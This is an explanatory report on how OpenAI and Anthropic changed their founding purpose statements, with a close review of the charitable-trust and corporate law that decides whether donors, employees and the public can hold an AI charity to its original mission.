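# What AI organizations owe employees and donors when they change their founding mission

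## Founding promises at AI organizations and how they changed

Several organizations that build advanced artificial intelligence began with a public statement of purpose that went beyond making and selling a good product. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote a public benefit into its legal articles and later published a safety policy. People donated money and took jobs partly because of such statements. Both organizations have since changed some of those statements, which raises the question of what they owe the people who donated or joined under the earlier terms.

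What AI organizations owe employees and donors is both a legal and a moral question. An organization may be morally bound by a promise that no court would enforce, so a lawful change to its mission can still leave someone with a fair complaint. Answering either question requires first knowing what the organizations promised, in which document, and what they changed.

### The layers of founding documents

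Some of an organization's founding documents bind it much more firmly than others. The most binding are the articles a corporation files with the state. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, these are called a certificate of incorporation, and the part that states what the corporation exists to do is the purpose clause. California's charity regulator holds a copy of OpenAI's first certificate, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). OpenAI's specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means releasing it for anyone to use and modify. Under a separate article, the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes.

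Despite that language, the clause was not procedurally hard to amend. Under the January 2016 bylaws, the sitting directors were the corporation's only members, and the members voted on amendments to the certificate. The directors could therefore restate the charity's purpose, and donors and employees had no say. The outside restraints on the directors were the law of charitable gifts and the state attorneys general who supervise charities.

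A charity also describes itself to the tax authorities. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI indicated in its 2016 application for tax exemption that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations and no role in developing commercial products. It must also briefly describe its mission on each annual return. The software developer Willison (2026) notes in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use that description to judge whether the organization still deserves its exemption. To change the description, OpenAI only has to write a different one on its next return.

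Published principles and policies, such as OpenAI's 2018 Charter and Anthropic's safety policy, are less binding. An organization can rewrite them without filing anything, unless it has tied them to a more binding document. In 2019, OpenAI tied its Charter to the operating agreement of its new for-profit arm, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

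The least binding commitments are statements leaders make while recruiting or raising money. "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2017. Leaders can stop repeating a remark like that without formally amending anything. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus for investors, but the words had no legal force. Litigants can still use such remarks in court as evidence of what a purpose clause means. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from former OpenAI employees, law professors and others, cites Frazier in its notes as saying that case law in both states allows this, though in Delaware only when the clause itself is ambiguous.

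The texts that are hardest for an organization to change tend to be the vaguest. As Frazier observes, many activities and structures would fit a purpose such as benefiting humanity. Promises specific enough for someone to notice a breach are mostly in texts the organization can change by itself.

### Nonprofit, capped-profit company and public benefit corporation

OpenAI has passed through three legal forms. A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn money and pay salaries, but it must use any surplus for its stated purpose. If it qualifies as a charity, it pays no federal income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. "Capped-profit company" is OpenAI's name for a for-profit business whose investors can earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. Any profit above that goes to the nonprofit that controls the company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company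 whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects.

The directors of a charity have to put its purpose first, while the directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance its purpose against other interests. *Not for Private Gain* argues that only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, which gives the people with a financial interest the final say.

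Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). In its certificate of incorporation, the company gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Since September 2023 it has also published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that it has revised several times. In October 2026 it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) to sell shares to the public. Experts told the Associated Press that the governance described in the filing gives the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

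### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. They announced a lab that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers promised $1 billion. It is unclear how much of that arrived, but Not for Private Gain puts OpenAI's total donations at $130.5 million.

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two of its commitments have caused argument ever since. The first is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The second is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case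 agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. In March they set up OpenAI LP, a capped-profit arm that limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that the duty to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation and replaced the purpose clause.

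On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, the main investor, and OpenAI's staff threatened consequences. Within days Altman was back and the directors who had opposed him were leaving. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, treats the episode as proof that the board could no longer protect the charity's assets. At a minimum, it shows that a board with full legal authority could not use that authority against the people who supplied the money and the labor.

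In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a for-profit business within two years. On December 27 OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Petitions and open letters followed. On May 5, 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

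OpenAI's restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the state's formal statement of no objection, which, like California's, came with conditions. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, still controls the business, now OpenAI Group PBC. Not for Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, judged the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

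Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve their tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal form. OpenAI's history mostly fits this conclusion, except in May 2025, when two public officials had the power to object.

### What happened to the wording

OpenAI has stated its purpose in several places, and they did not change together.

| Date | Document | Purpose as worded |
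|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" |
| 2016 | Tax return | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" |
| 2018 | Charter | "ensure that artificial general intelligence … benefits all of humanity" |
| April 2020 | Amended certificate | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
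| 2022 | Tax return | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Tax return | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| April 2026 | *Our principles* | "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI's 2015 purpose clause does not mention AGI, although the AGI mission is commonly dated to the founding. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and then chose a charity to pursue it, and Frazier also treats the phrase as original. The difference matters because anyone who gave before April 2020 gave to a corporation whose filed purpose was to fund and distribute AI technology, with open-sourcing "when applicable". OpenAI can fairly reply that the spirit was the same from the start, since the 2015 announcement was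 already about benefiting humanity, but a donor who read the filed text may disagree.

A second account, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), reported that OpenAI's 2024 tax return dropped the word "safely" and that every earlier return had included it. Willison's year-by-year comparison, which counts five revisions rather than six, shows that "safely" first appeared in 2022, although earlier returns mentioned "safe AI technology". The 2024 wording had been in the purpose clause since 2020, so OpenAI's legal purpose did not change. OpenAI says it changed the words "to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University scholar who first noticed the deletion, argues more convincingly that it is hard to hold a board accountable for safety if the mission omits it. The amended 2020 certificate mentions safe development, but only as something the corporation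 "may" support. A memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) partly fills this gap by requiring the PBC's board to consider only the mission when it decides safety and security questions.

An outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's public statements whether the Charter's promise to stop competing still stands. On April 26, 2026, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission and set out five principles, which did not include the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In a policy agenda published that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. But OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. In August 2026 its website still carried the text, including the promise and the sentence about fiduciary duty.

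The closest provision to the missing clause in the new text says that OpenAI expects to need to work at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. It does not specify what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to give way. Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the text containing that promise does not explain why the clause is missing.

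### Ends, means and constraints

A change at an organization raises the question of what it owes donors and employees only if it changes the mission, meaning the ends the organization pursues or a constraint it presented as defining it. Changes of means affect neither. No organization can promise never to change how it works, and few donors or employees would want it to.

OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019 is the clearest change in how it pursued its mission. OpenAI says the mission has remained its "North Star" while its structure evolved under competition from companies focused on private gain. Altman explained in May 2025 that the founders had no "detailed sense" in 2015 of how they would carry out the mission. This is a decent defense, because although the arm departed from what OpenAI had told the IRS in 2016, that was a plan, and the nonprofit kept its purpose and its control.

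OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have turned its nonprofit from a body set up to steer AGI into a funder of health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that this would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history and multiply its donors' gifts "manyfold". Not for Private Gain compared the plan to a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pursue other good causes. It added that donors who wanted a large return for charity in general had more direct ways to get one. OpenAI gave up the plan, but some of its causes survive in the OpenAI Foundation, whose first programs include life sciences and curing diseases as well as making society resilient to AI. The foundation's mission statement still names AGI.

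OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed its profit cap. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company had given the cap as a reason it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that the cap was one of the features that kept OpenAI on its mission. The wording of the mission has not changed, so on paper OpenAI's goals are the same, but anyone who trusted the company because of the cap has lost that reason. Such a constraint should be counted with the goals because OpenAI had offered it as grounds for trust.

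OpenAI's deletion of its open-source wording in 2020 is one of the changes that are hard to classify. The petitioners call it an illegal diversion of charitable assets, though they acknowledge reasons to worry about open-source AI. But the clause was qualified by "when applicable", and the Charter had said in 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce publishing. Open-sourcing also looks more like a means to public benefit than an end in itself. Still, OpenAI had put it in the purpose clause, where donors would reasonably take it for more than a working method.

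### Who relied on the promises

People rely on a statement when they act on it in a way that leaves them worse off if it proves false or whoever made it withdraws it. Four groups relied on statements in this way at OpenAI, on quite different terms.

Donors got only a tax deduction and the purpose itself in return, so a change of purpose takes away everything they paid for. They cannot ask for their money back as a customer might. They also kept little say over how it was used, since OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave it "complete control and discretion over the use of all contributions" unless its board decided otherwise.

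OpenAI's employees gave years of work in return for salaries and, from 2019, a financial stake. Unlike donors, they can leave. Their interests also conflict, because the cap on returns that protected the mission limited what they could earn. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff helped defeat the nonprofit board, but in April 2025 ten former employees signed the letter asking the attorneys general to keep that board in charge. Any claim about what employees are owed has to account for both positions.

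OpenAI's investors had lawyers and contracts. In 2019, they agreed in writing that the mission could cost them their money, and investors in 2024 negotiated terms that pushed the company to restructure. Investors can also take a company's mission into account when deciding how much to pay for its stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to weigh the public benefit could lead some investors to discount its stock. An investor who bought at that discount has little reason to complain when the company honors the duty.

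OpenAI named the public as its beneficiary, and the public helped fund it through the tax exemption. Frazier describes OpenAI as having effectively made a contract with California and Delaware to keep to its mission, but this is a figure of speech, and citizens cannot sue to enforce it. Altman said of the Charter in 2018 that "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable". When people tried to do so in April 2025, their available option was to write to two attorneys general and ask them to act.

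## When a gift binds a charity to its original purpose

A donor who objects to a charity's change of mission has a legal complaint only if the gift tied the money to the old mission. Few donors include such a restriction, so disputes are usually about the charity's own purpose clause and what the board may do with money it already holds after rewriting that clause.

State law determines when a gift binds a charity to its original purpose, and the rules vary by state. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its offices and assets in California, so either state's rules might apply to it.

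### Donor intent and four kinds of gift

In law, donor intent means the purpose a donor expressed in the terms of a gift at the time of giving, as a court would read those terms. Judges look for that purpose in the wording of the whole document and the circumstances around it, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did in *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986). They do not count the donor's private assumptions or later wishes.

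A restricted gift is a donation that the charity may use only for the purpose the donor specified. If someone gives a university $1 million for chemistry scholarships, the university cannot spend it on a library, even though libraries are within its purposes. A trusts textbook, CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, quotes the standard rule from a 1997 Connecticut case: a charitable corporation that takes property on such terms has a duty to use it for that purpose, and the attorney general can enforce the duty.

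In a gift on condition, the donor specifies an event that will cause the charity to lose the property. For example, a family might give land for a school under a deed that returns the land to them if the school closes. A charity that misuses a restricted gift can instead expect an order to use it properly. Because forfeiture is much harsher, courts usually read unclear wording as a restriction rather than a condition.

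An unrestricted gift comes with no instructions, so the charity can spend it on any of its activities. But the donor still chose an organization with a stated purpose, and someone who gives to a cancer charity does not expect to fund an opera. These gifts cause most of the difficulty because the only written limit on their use is the charity's own statement of purpose, which it may be able to change.

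A donor may also express a mere hope, which has no legal force. *Oberly v. Kirby*, decided by the Supreme Court of Delaware in 1991, is an example. Allan Kirby Sr., who left about a million shares to his family's foundation, wrote in a 1966 letter that he wished his descendants would take an interest in managing it. When one of his children later pushed the other three off the board, those three relied on the letter. The court called it a "legally insignificant expression of his hopes for the future". Kirby could have put a guarantee into the foundation's governing documents but did not. The judges would have consulted the letter only if those documents had been ambiguous.

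### How words become a restriction

The words of a gift bind a charity only if they impose a duty rather than state a preference. "To be used only for research" imposes a duty, while "I would love to see this go to research" usually just states a preference. The terms must also be part of the gift when the charity accepts it, so a donor who gives money without restrictions cannot impose them later.

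The words that restrict a gift can come from the charity itself. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model law that nearly every state has adopted, includes a charity's own solicitations in its definition of a "gift instrument." If a hospital mails an appeal for a new scanner and people send checks in reply, the appeal can set the terms of their gifts.

General campaign publicity is weaker evidence of a binding purpose. Brody (2004) cites a federal appeals court decision under North Carolina law about the March of Dimes, the annual campaign against polio. The court refused to hold the charity to the particular purpose its publicity had described. It found "no basis for an inference" that donors had meant to stop the charity from changing its plans to work more effectively, at least while local polio patients still received proper care.

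OpenAI's 2015 announcement looks more like campaign publicity than like the scanner appeal, because it described an aim and did not ask for money for a specific use. A donor who wanted to prevent OpenAI from ever forming a for-profit arm would have been safer putting that condition in writing. The purpose clause is a firmer basis for a claim than the announcement, because OpenAI filed it with the state and it covered every gift, whether or not the donor had read it.

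### Ways to lift a restriction

The simplest way to lift a restriction is to ask the donor. Under the uniform act, a charity can remove or change a restriction if the donor consents in writing, as long as the money still goes to one of the charity's charitable purposes. This is practical with one living donor but nearly impossible with thousands of donors or a dead one. Consent doesn't help with an unrestricted gift, because the donor imposed no restriction to release. Any limit on that money comes from the charity's purpose clause.

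Without consent, the charity normally has to go to court. Under the doctrine of cy pres, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible", a court can redirect charitable assets to a similar purpose when the original one has failed. The court first asks whether the purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. A fund for smallpox patients fails because there are none, and $50 million for the upkeep of one village drinking fountain would be wasteful. Traditionally, the court then asks whether the donor had a "general charitable intent", meaning that the donor would have preferred a related use to having the gift fail. Many states now presume this intent. Finally, the court approves a new purpose close to the old one, without considering whether a quite different use would do more good.

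Under the uniform act's version of these tests, a court may change a fund's purpose on the same four grounds, but the change must be consistent with the purposes expressed in the gift, and the attorney general must first have a chance to be heard. The court has wider grounds for changing restrictions on how the charity manages or invests the fund. It can also change those because of circumstances the donor did not foresee, if doing so would further the fund's purposes.

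Under the uniform text, a charity can act without a court only if the fund is worth less than $25,000, is more than 20 years old, and has a restriction that meets one of the four tests. The charity must also give the attorney general 60 days' notice and keep to the purposes expressed in the gift. Some states have raised the dollar limit.

The act may not cover an AI charity's most important asset, because it excludes "program-related assets", which a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose and not as an investment. A nonprofit that owns a company in order to steer the company's AI development could well hold such an asset, and would then have to rely on cy pres.

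Donors can also build flexibility into their gifts. Mary Ida Converse, whose 1932 trust paid for the hospital in the *Hahnemann* case, wanted it to practice homeopathy. But she let the hospital corporation relax that requirement if it found strict adherence "unwise or impracticable", and let it support convalescent homes if it reached the same conclusion about running a hospital. The corporation's decision would be final. When the board set out to sell the hospital in the 1980s, the record contained no such decision, and the court held that the board could not give up the hospital and redirect Converse's money until it had made one.

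### Spending old money on a new purpose

A charity can amend its purpose clause by a vote, whereas cy pres requires a court and a failed purpose. The Delaware Code lets a corporation amend its certificate to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes, and OpenAI's directors could do this by themselves. If an amendment also freed the money a charity already held from its original purpose, few boards would use cy pres.

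The leading California case is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, which the state supreme court decided in 1964. The college had trained osteopaths since 1914 and held more than $1.5 million in assets. Osteopaths were fully licensed doctors who formed a separate profession and emphasized the muscles, the skeleton and treatment by hand. In 1961 most of the trustees resolved to seek approval for the college as a conventional medical school, and they removed "osteopathic" from its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and declined to act, reasoning that it would not harm the public interest.

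Justice Roger Traynor called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect". The college could use its assets "only for the purposes for which they were received in trust", even if another use would also have public value. The trustees pointed out that their articles covered "all branches of learning" related to health. Traynor read those words as part of a purpose to run an osteopathic college, which could teach conventional medicine as far as that helped to train osteopaths. The ruling was preliminary and did not find that the trustees had broken the trust. The court assumed that the complaint's allegations were true, reversed the dismissal and left cy pres aside in a footnote.

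Thirteen years later, the California Court of Appeal applied the principle to undisputed facts in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). The Queen of Angels corporation had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the building to a commercial operator for 25 years, for at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in the east and south of the city. Clinics clearly fell within some of the purposes in the corporation's articles of incorporation, such as medical treatment and "acts of Christian charity".

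The court accepted that and still ruled against the corporation, because running a hospital was its primary purpose and its other purposes centered on it. In the court's view, the corporation had bound itself further by describing itself as a hospital to the tax authorities and raising money from the public for hospital purposes. It could keep the hospital and add clinics, or close the hospital and lose its assets to the successors named in its articles. It could not close the hospital and keep the assets, however worthy the clinics were.

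The court based this result on a rule that the Supreme Court of California had stated in *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953). Under that rule, a charitable corporation holds all its assets in charitable trust because of its declared purposes, even if its donors specified no purpose.

The same judges rejected a plan to pay for labor that had been donated. The religious order whose sisters had worked at the hospital claimed $16 million for their past services. The board settled by promising a pension of $200 a month to each of the order's sisters over 70, whether or not she had ever worked there. But the hospital had paid everything the order asked for at the time, and both sides had regarded the rest of the work as donated. The trial court had found that the pension plan would divert charitable assets, and the appeal judges agreed that it was invalid. Under this ruling, a board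 that feels a moral debt to staff who accept low pay for the sake of a mission may not be free to pay it out of charitable funds.

Neither of these California boards had amended its purpose clause to fit the new use, so the cases leave open whether an amendment would have permitted it. In *Queen of Angels* the court asked whether the articles authorized the new purpose, and a board could try to pass that test by amending the articles first. Traynor's wording in *Holt* is harder to get around because it refers to the purposes for which the charity received the money, and no later amendment can change those. His is also the better reading, because otherwise the trustees' only fault in both cases would have been failing to amend the articles.

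In September 1985, the board of Hahnemann Hospital in Massachusetts added new purposes to the charity's articles. The hospital, which began as a homeopathic charity in 1892, had agreed to sell all its assets to a for-profit company, and the board planned to turn the charity into a grant-maker. The broadest new purpose was "any activity that promotes the health of the general public". The attorney general argued that a charity could adopt only amendments that furthered its dominant purpose. The court would not read that limit into a statute that appeared to permit any change of purpose, and it left the amendment in place.

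The hospital had adopted the terms of the Converse trust in its by-laws and agreed never to amend the by-laws in a way that conflicted with those terms. The court treated this as a promise to every donor, so even unrestricted gifts made before the amendment had to be used within the trust's terms, which allowed for hospitals and convalescent homes but not for public health in general. The hospital could use unrestricted gifts made after the amendment for its new purpose.

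Because this holding rests on an unusual by-law, it does not settle what happens at a charity without one. The judges called the relationship between the hospital and the trust "unique" and expressly left open the attorney general's broader argument that abandoning the founding purpose would itself wrong the donors of unrestricted gifts. But they warned that if a charity could spend unrestricted funds on anything it chose to write into its charter, it would have "unfettered discretion" and could avoid dissolution by reconstituting itself. In a footnote they repeated the attorney general's example of people who give to a home for abandoned animals and do not expect a future board to take up vivisection. These comments do not bind later courts, but they show that the judges leaned toward the attorney general's argument. Massachusetts later passed a law requiring charities to notify the attorney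 general before they sell substantially all their assets and materially change their activities.

Delaware's highest court took a different view in *Oberly*, reasoning that someone who endows a charitable corporation gives the money "outright to the corporation to be used for its corporate purposes". Part of the case concerned a 1985 deal in which the Kirby family's foundation exchanged its shares in Alleghany, a company in which all four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of stock, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. The attorney general wanted the court to apply trust law, which all but prohibits trustees from making deals in which they have a personal interest. The court instead applied corporate law, under which such a deal stands if it is fair, and found this one fair. A founder who wants trust law's stricter rules can set up a trust.

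Under corporate law, the people who control a charitable corporation still have a "special duty" to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers, even if disinterested directors approve it. Not for Private Gain relied on this passage to argue that OpenAI could not lawfully give up nonprofit control.

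The foundation in *Oberly* had not changed its purposes, which covered charitable, religious, scientific, literary and educational work of all kinds. The court therefore did not need to decide whether "its corporate purposes" means the purposes when the gift was made or when the board spends it. Its main precedent, *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), does not settle the question either, because the charity in that case had granted about 55% of its assets to a new foundation with the same purposes.

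By default, a California charity holds an ordinary gift in trust, most likely for the purposes the charity had when it received the money. A Delaware charity owns the gift outright, and a board that has lawfully amended the certificate can plausibly argue that it may spend old money on new purposes. If the special duty protects only the goals the certificate currently lists, the board can escape the duty by amending the certificate. The court derived the duty from the fact that the foundation "was created for a limited charitable purpose", which suggests that the duty protects the original goals, but the outcome of the case did not depend on that question.

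Scholars also disagree about which starting point is better. Katz (2005), in *Let Charitable Directors Direct*, argues that trust law should not curb a board's discretion over a charity's mission and its unrestricted assets. He accepts that a gap between what donors want and what directors want is sometimes a failure of accountability. In favor of his position, circumstances change, directors know things past donors could not have known, and donors who care about a particular use can restrict their gifts. But many donors rely on the purpose clause so that they do not have to draft their own terms, and a rule that protected only restricted gifts would mostly protect donors with lawyers.

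### A worked example

Suppose a charity's purpose clause commits it to running a hospital. The charity receives $10 million with no instructions and $5 million that the donor earmarks for the hospital's burns unit. The board then amends the clause so that the charity's purpose is to make grants for public health. After the amendment, the charity receives another $20 million with no instructions. It has not yet spent any of the money.

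| Rule | $10 million, unrestricted, before the amendment | $5 million, earmarked | $20 million, unrestricted, after the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, on Traynor's wording in *Holt* | Purpose A | Burns unit | Purpose B |
| Massachusetts, if the by-laws promised donors to keep to purpose A | Purpose A | Burns unit | Purpose B |
| Massachusetts, without such a promise | Undecided; the judges' comments favor A or something similar | Burns unit | Purpose B |
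| Delaware, if the current certificate controls | Purpose B | Burns unit | Purpose B |
| Delaware, if the special duty protects the original goals | Purpose A | Burns unit | Purpose B |

The rules differ only on the $10 million. Everywhere, the burns unit keeps its $5 million until the donor or a court releases it, and the last $20 million can go to public health because those donors gave to a charity that already had purpose B. In practice, a charity under the stricter rules would need to keep separate accounts to show later what it had spent each pool of money on.

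Now suppose that the charity invested the first $15 million and it grew to $15 billion before the last $20 million arrived. Under ordinary trust principles, the growth must be used for the same purpose as the original money. Under Traynor's rule, the hospital and its burns unit keep $15 billion of the charity's $15.02 billion, or 99.9%. On the permissive reading of Delaware law, only the burns unit's $5 billion stays restricted, and the board can redirect the other two-thirds of the assets. The growth raises the amount that depends on the choice of rule from $10 million to $10 billion.

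Growth on that scale also strengthens the case for cy pres, at least when the gift's purpose is narrow. No burns unit can use $5 billion, so the charity could ask a court to find the restriction wasteful and send the surplus to burns treatment elsewhere. A charity whose purpose is to make sure AGI benefits all of humanity would have trouble making the same request, because it is hard to say how much money would be too much.

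### The dispute over OpenAI's assets

In *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), the UCLA nonprofit law specialists Jill Horwitz and Rose Chan Loui argued that OpenAI's December 2024 plan would probably fail the cy pres tests. The plan would have ended nonprofit control and turned the nonprofit into a grant-maker. They took OpenAI's purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, from the certificate as amended in 2020. That purpose is neither unlawful nor impossible. A court would also be unlikely to find it wasteful, because a purpose is wasteful when a charity has more assets than it needs, and OpenAI said it had too little capital.

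This left impracticability, which Horwitz and Chan Loui describe as ill-defined and rarely applied. They thought investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints was unlikely to persuade a court, because OpenAI's purpose is to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. They also doubted that grants for health care and education were close enough to the original purpose, even if a court had agreed that it needed changing.

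In their view, the nonprofit could stop being the parent company and pursue something close to its original purpose from outside, on three conditions. It would have to receive fair market value for its assets, including compensation for the loss of control. A majority of its board would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. And its work should include monitoring and reporting on AI companies, including the new OpenAI.

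OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, does not argue cy pres, but its claims could support a reply on impracticability. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier, and that donations could never have paid for that. It said that many potential investors had turned it down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made structural change a condition. It also said that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would develop AGI, and OpenAI would be less able to make AGI beneficial.

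This argument is serious if influencing AGI requires building it, as OpenAI has maintained since its Charter. But Chan Loui notes in ProMarket that OpenAI completed a $40 billion funding round in April 2025, while the nonprofit was still in control. OpenAI might have had to return $20 billion of that if it did not restructure by the end of the year. A court might be reluctant to find a purpose impracticable when the charity itself agreed to the terms that made it so.

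As Chan Loui understood it, OpenAI defended the December plan by arguing that the nonprofit would change its activities but not its purpose, since it would still benefit humanity by giving money away. She finds this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity is overseeing how a company develops AGI. She is careful to say that a charity needs a court's permission to change its purpose "at least" for assets already devoted to the old one. That rule fits *Holt* well but is less certain for a Delaware corporation, and neither of the two articles discusses *Oberly*. Horwitz and Chan Loui call the legal principles "straightforward", which overstates how much the Delaware court has settled.

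OpenAI's letter of May 15, 2025 answered the coalition of nonprofits behind the *Petition for Attorney General Action*. By then OpenAI had dropped the December plan and was defending a revised one that would keep the nonprofit in control. It denied breaching any charitable trust. Even if it held all its assets in such a trust, it argued, they were mainly the nonprofit's equity in the capped-profit company, and nobody had diverted that equity to private or non-charitable uses. It said the nonprofit had transferred assets to the company in 2019 in return for a stake that an independent valuation put at the assets' fair market value. It also argued that employees' financial interests served the mission, because OpenAI could not attract the necessary talent without them.

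In its reply, OpenAI declined to argue over whether California or Delaware law applied. It also did not address whether Elon Musk's early donations had created an enforceable trust, noting that the question was before a court. The same case tested who may sue over a charitable purpose.

The fair-value point is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI gave charitable assets away. If the original assets were in trust, the trust would carry over to the equity the nonprofit received for them. OpenAI was also right that its conduct did not resemble the facts of the California cases it discussed. In the Supreme Court of California's *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), for example, the attorney general was pursuing real estate that a nonprofit had distributed to its own members.

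However, it did not discuss *Holt* or *Queen of Angels*, which are the harder cases for it. Conventional medical training and free clinics are charitable uses, but the courts objected because the boards were moving assets away from the purpose for which the charity held them. A charity therefore cannot meet the California test just by showing that no asset went to a private or non-charitable use.

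OpenAI's better defense is that its purpose stayed the same and the nonprofit stayed in control. This removed most of what Horwitz and Chan Loui had objected to. That October, the attorneys general accepted a version of the revised plan, with conditions.

If the donors' money did bind OpenAI's nonprofit, the amount at stake has grown even faster than in the worked example. The April 2025 funding round valued the whole business at $300 billion, about 2,300 times the $130.5 million that donors had given. Investors also have claims on that value, having supplied more than $20 billion under the capped-profit structure, according to an estimate Chan Loui cites. A trust over the early donations would cover only the nonprofit's share of the company, including all of that share's growth.

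People who gave before April 2020 have another argument, which neither side made. Under Traynor's rule, their donations are bound to the 2015 purposes of funding and distributing AI technology and open-sourcing it "when applicable", not to the AGI mission that replaced them. A donor could also compare the 2015 certificate's irrevocable dedication of OpenAI's property with the promise in Hahnemann's by-laws, but the comparison is imperfect because "irrevocably dedicated" is also a standard phrase in California tax law, where it means only that the assets must always be used for charity.

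Even if the argument succeeded, these donors would gain little from it now. OpenAI still develops and distributes AI technology on a vast scale, and the phrase "when applicable" gives the board wide discretion over open-sourcing. The donors would have had a much stronger claim against the December 2024 plan, which would have taken the nonprofit out of AI development.

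## Who can enforce the purpose: Musk v. OpenAI

A rule that binds a charity to its original purpose has little effect unless someone can take the charity to court. Donors usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. But a federal judge in California let Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, take a claim for breach of charitable trust to trial in 2026. He lost because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him.

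### Why the attorney general usually sues

The named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue if the trustee misuses the money. A charity serves the public, and no ordinary member of the public has a large enough stake to sue on everyone's behalf, so the state attorney general sues instead. Under the traditional rule, the donor cannot sue either, because someone who has completed a gift has no more legal interest in the money than any other citizen. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, expressly excluded the settlor (the person who creates a trust) from those who could sue to enforce a charitable trust.

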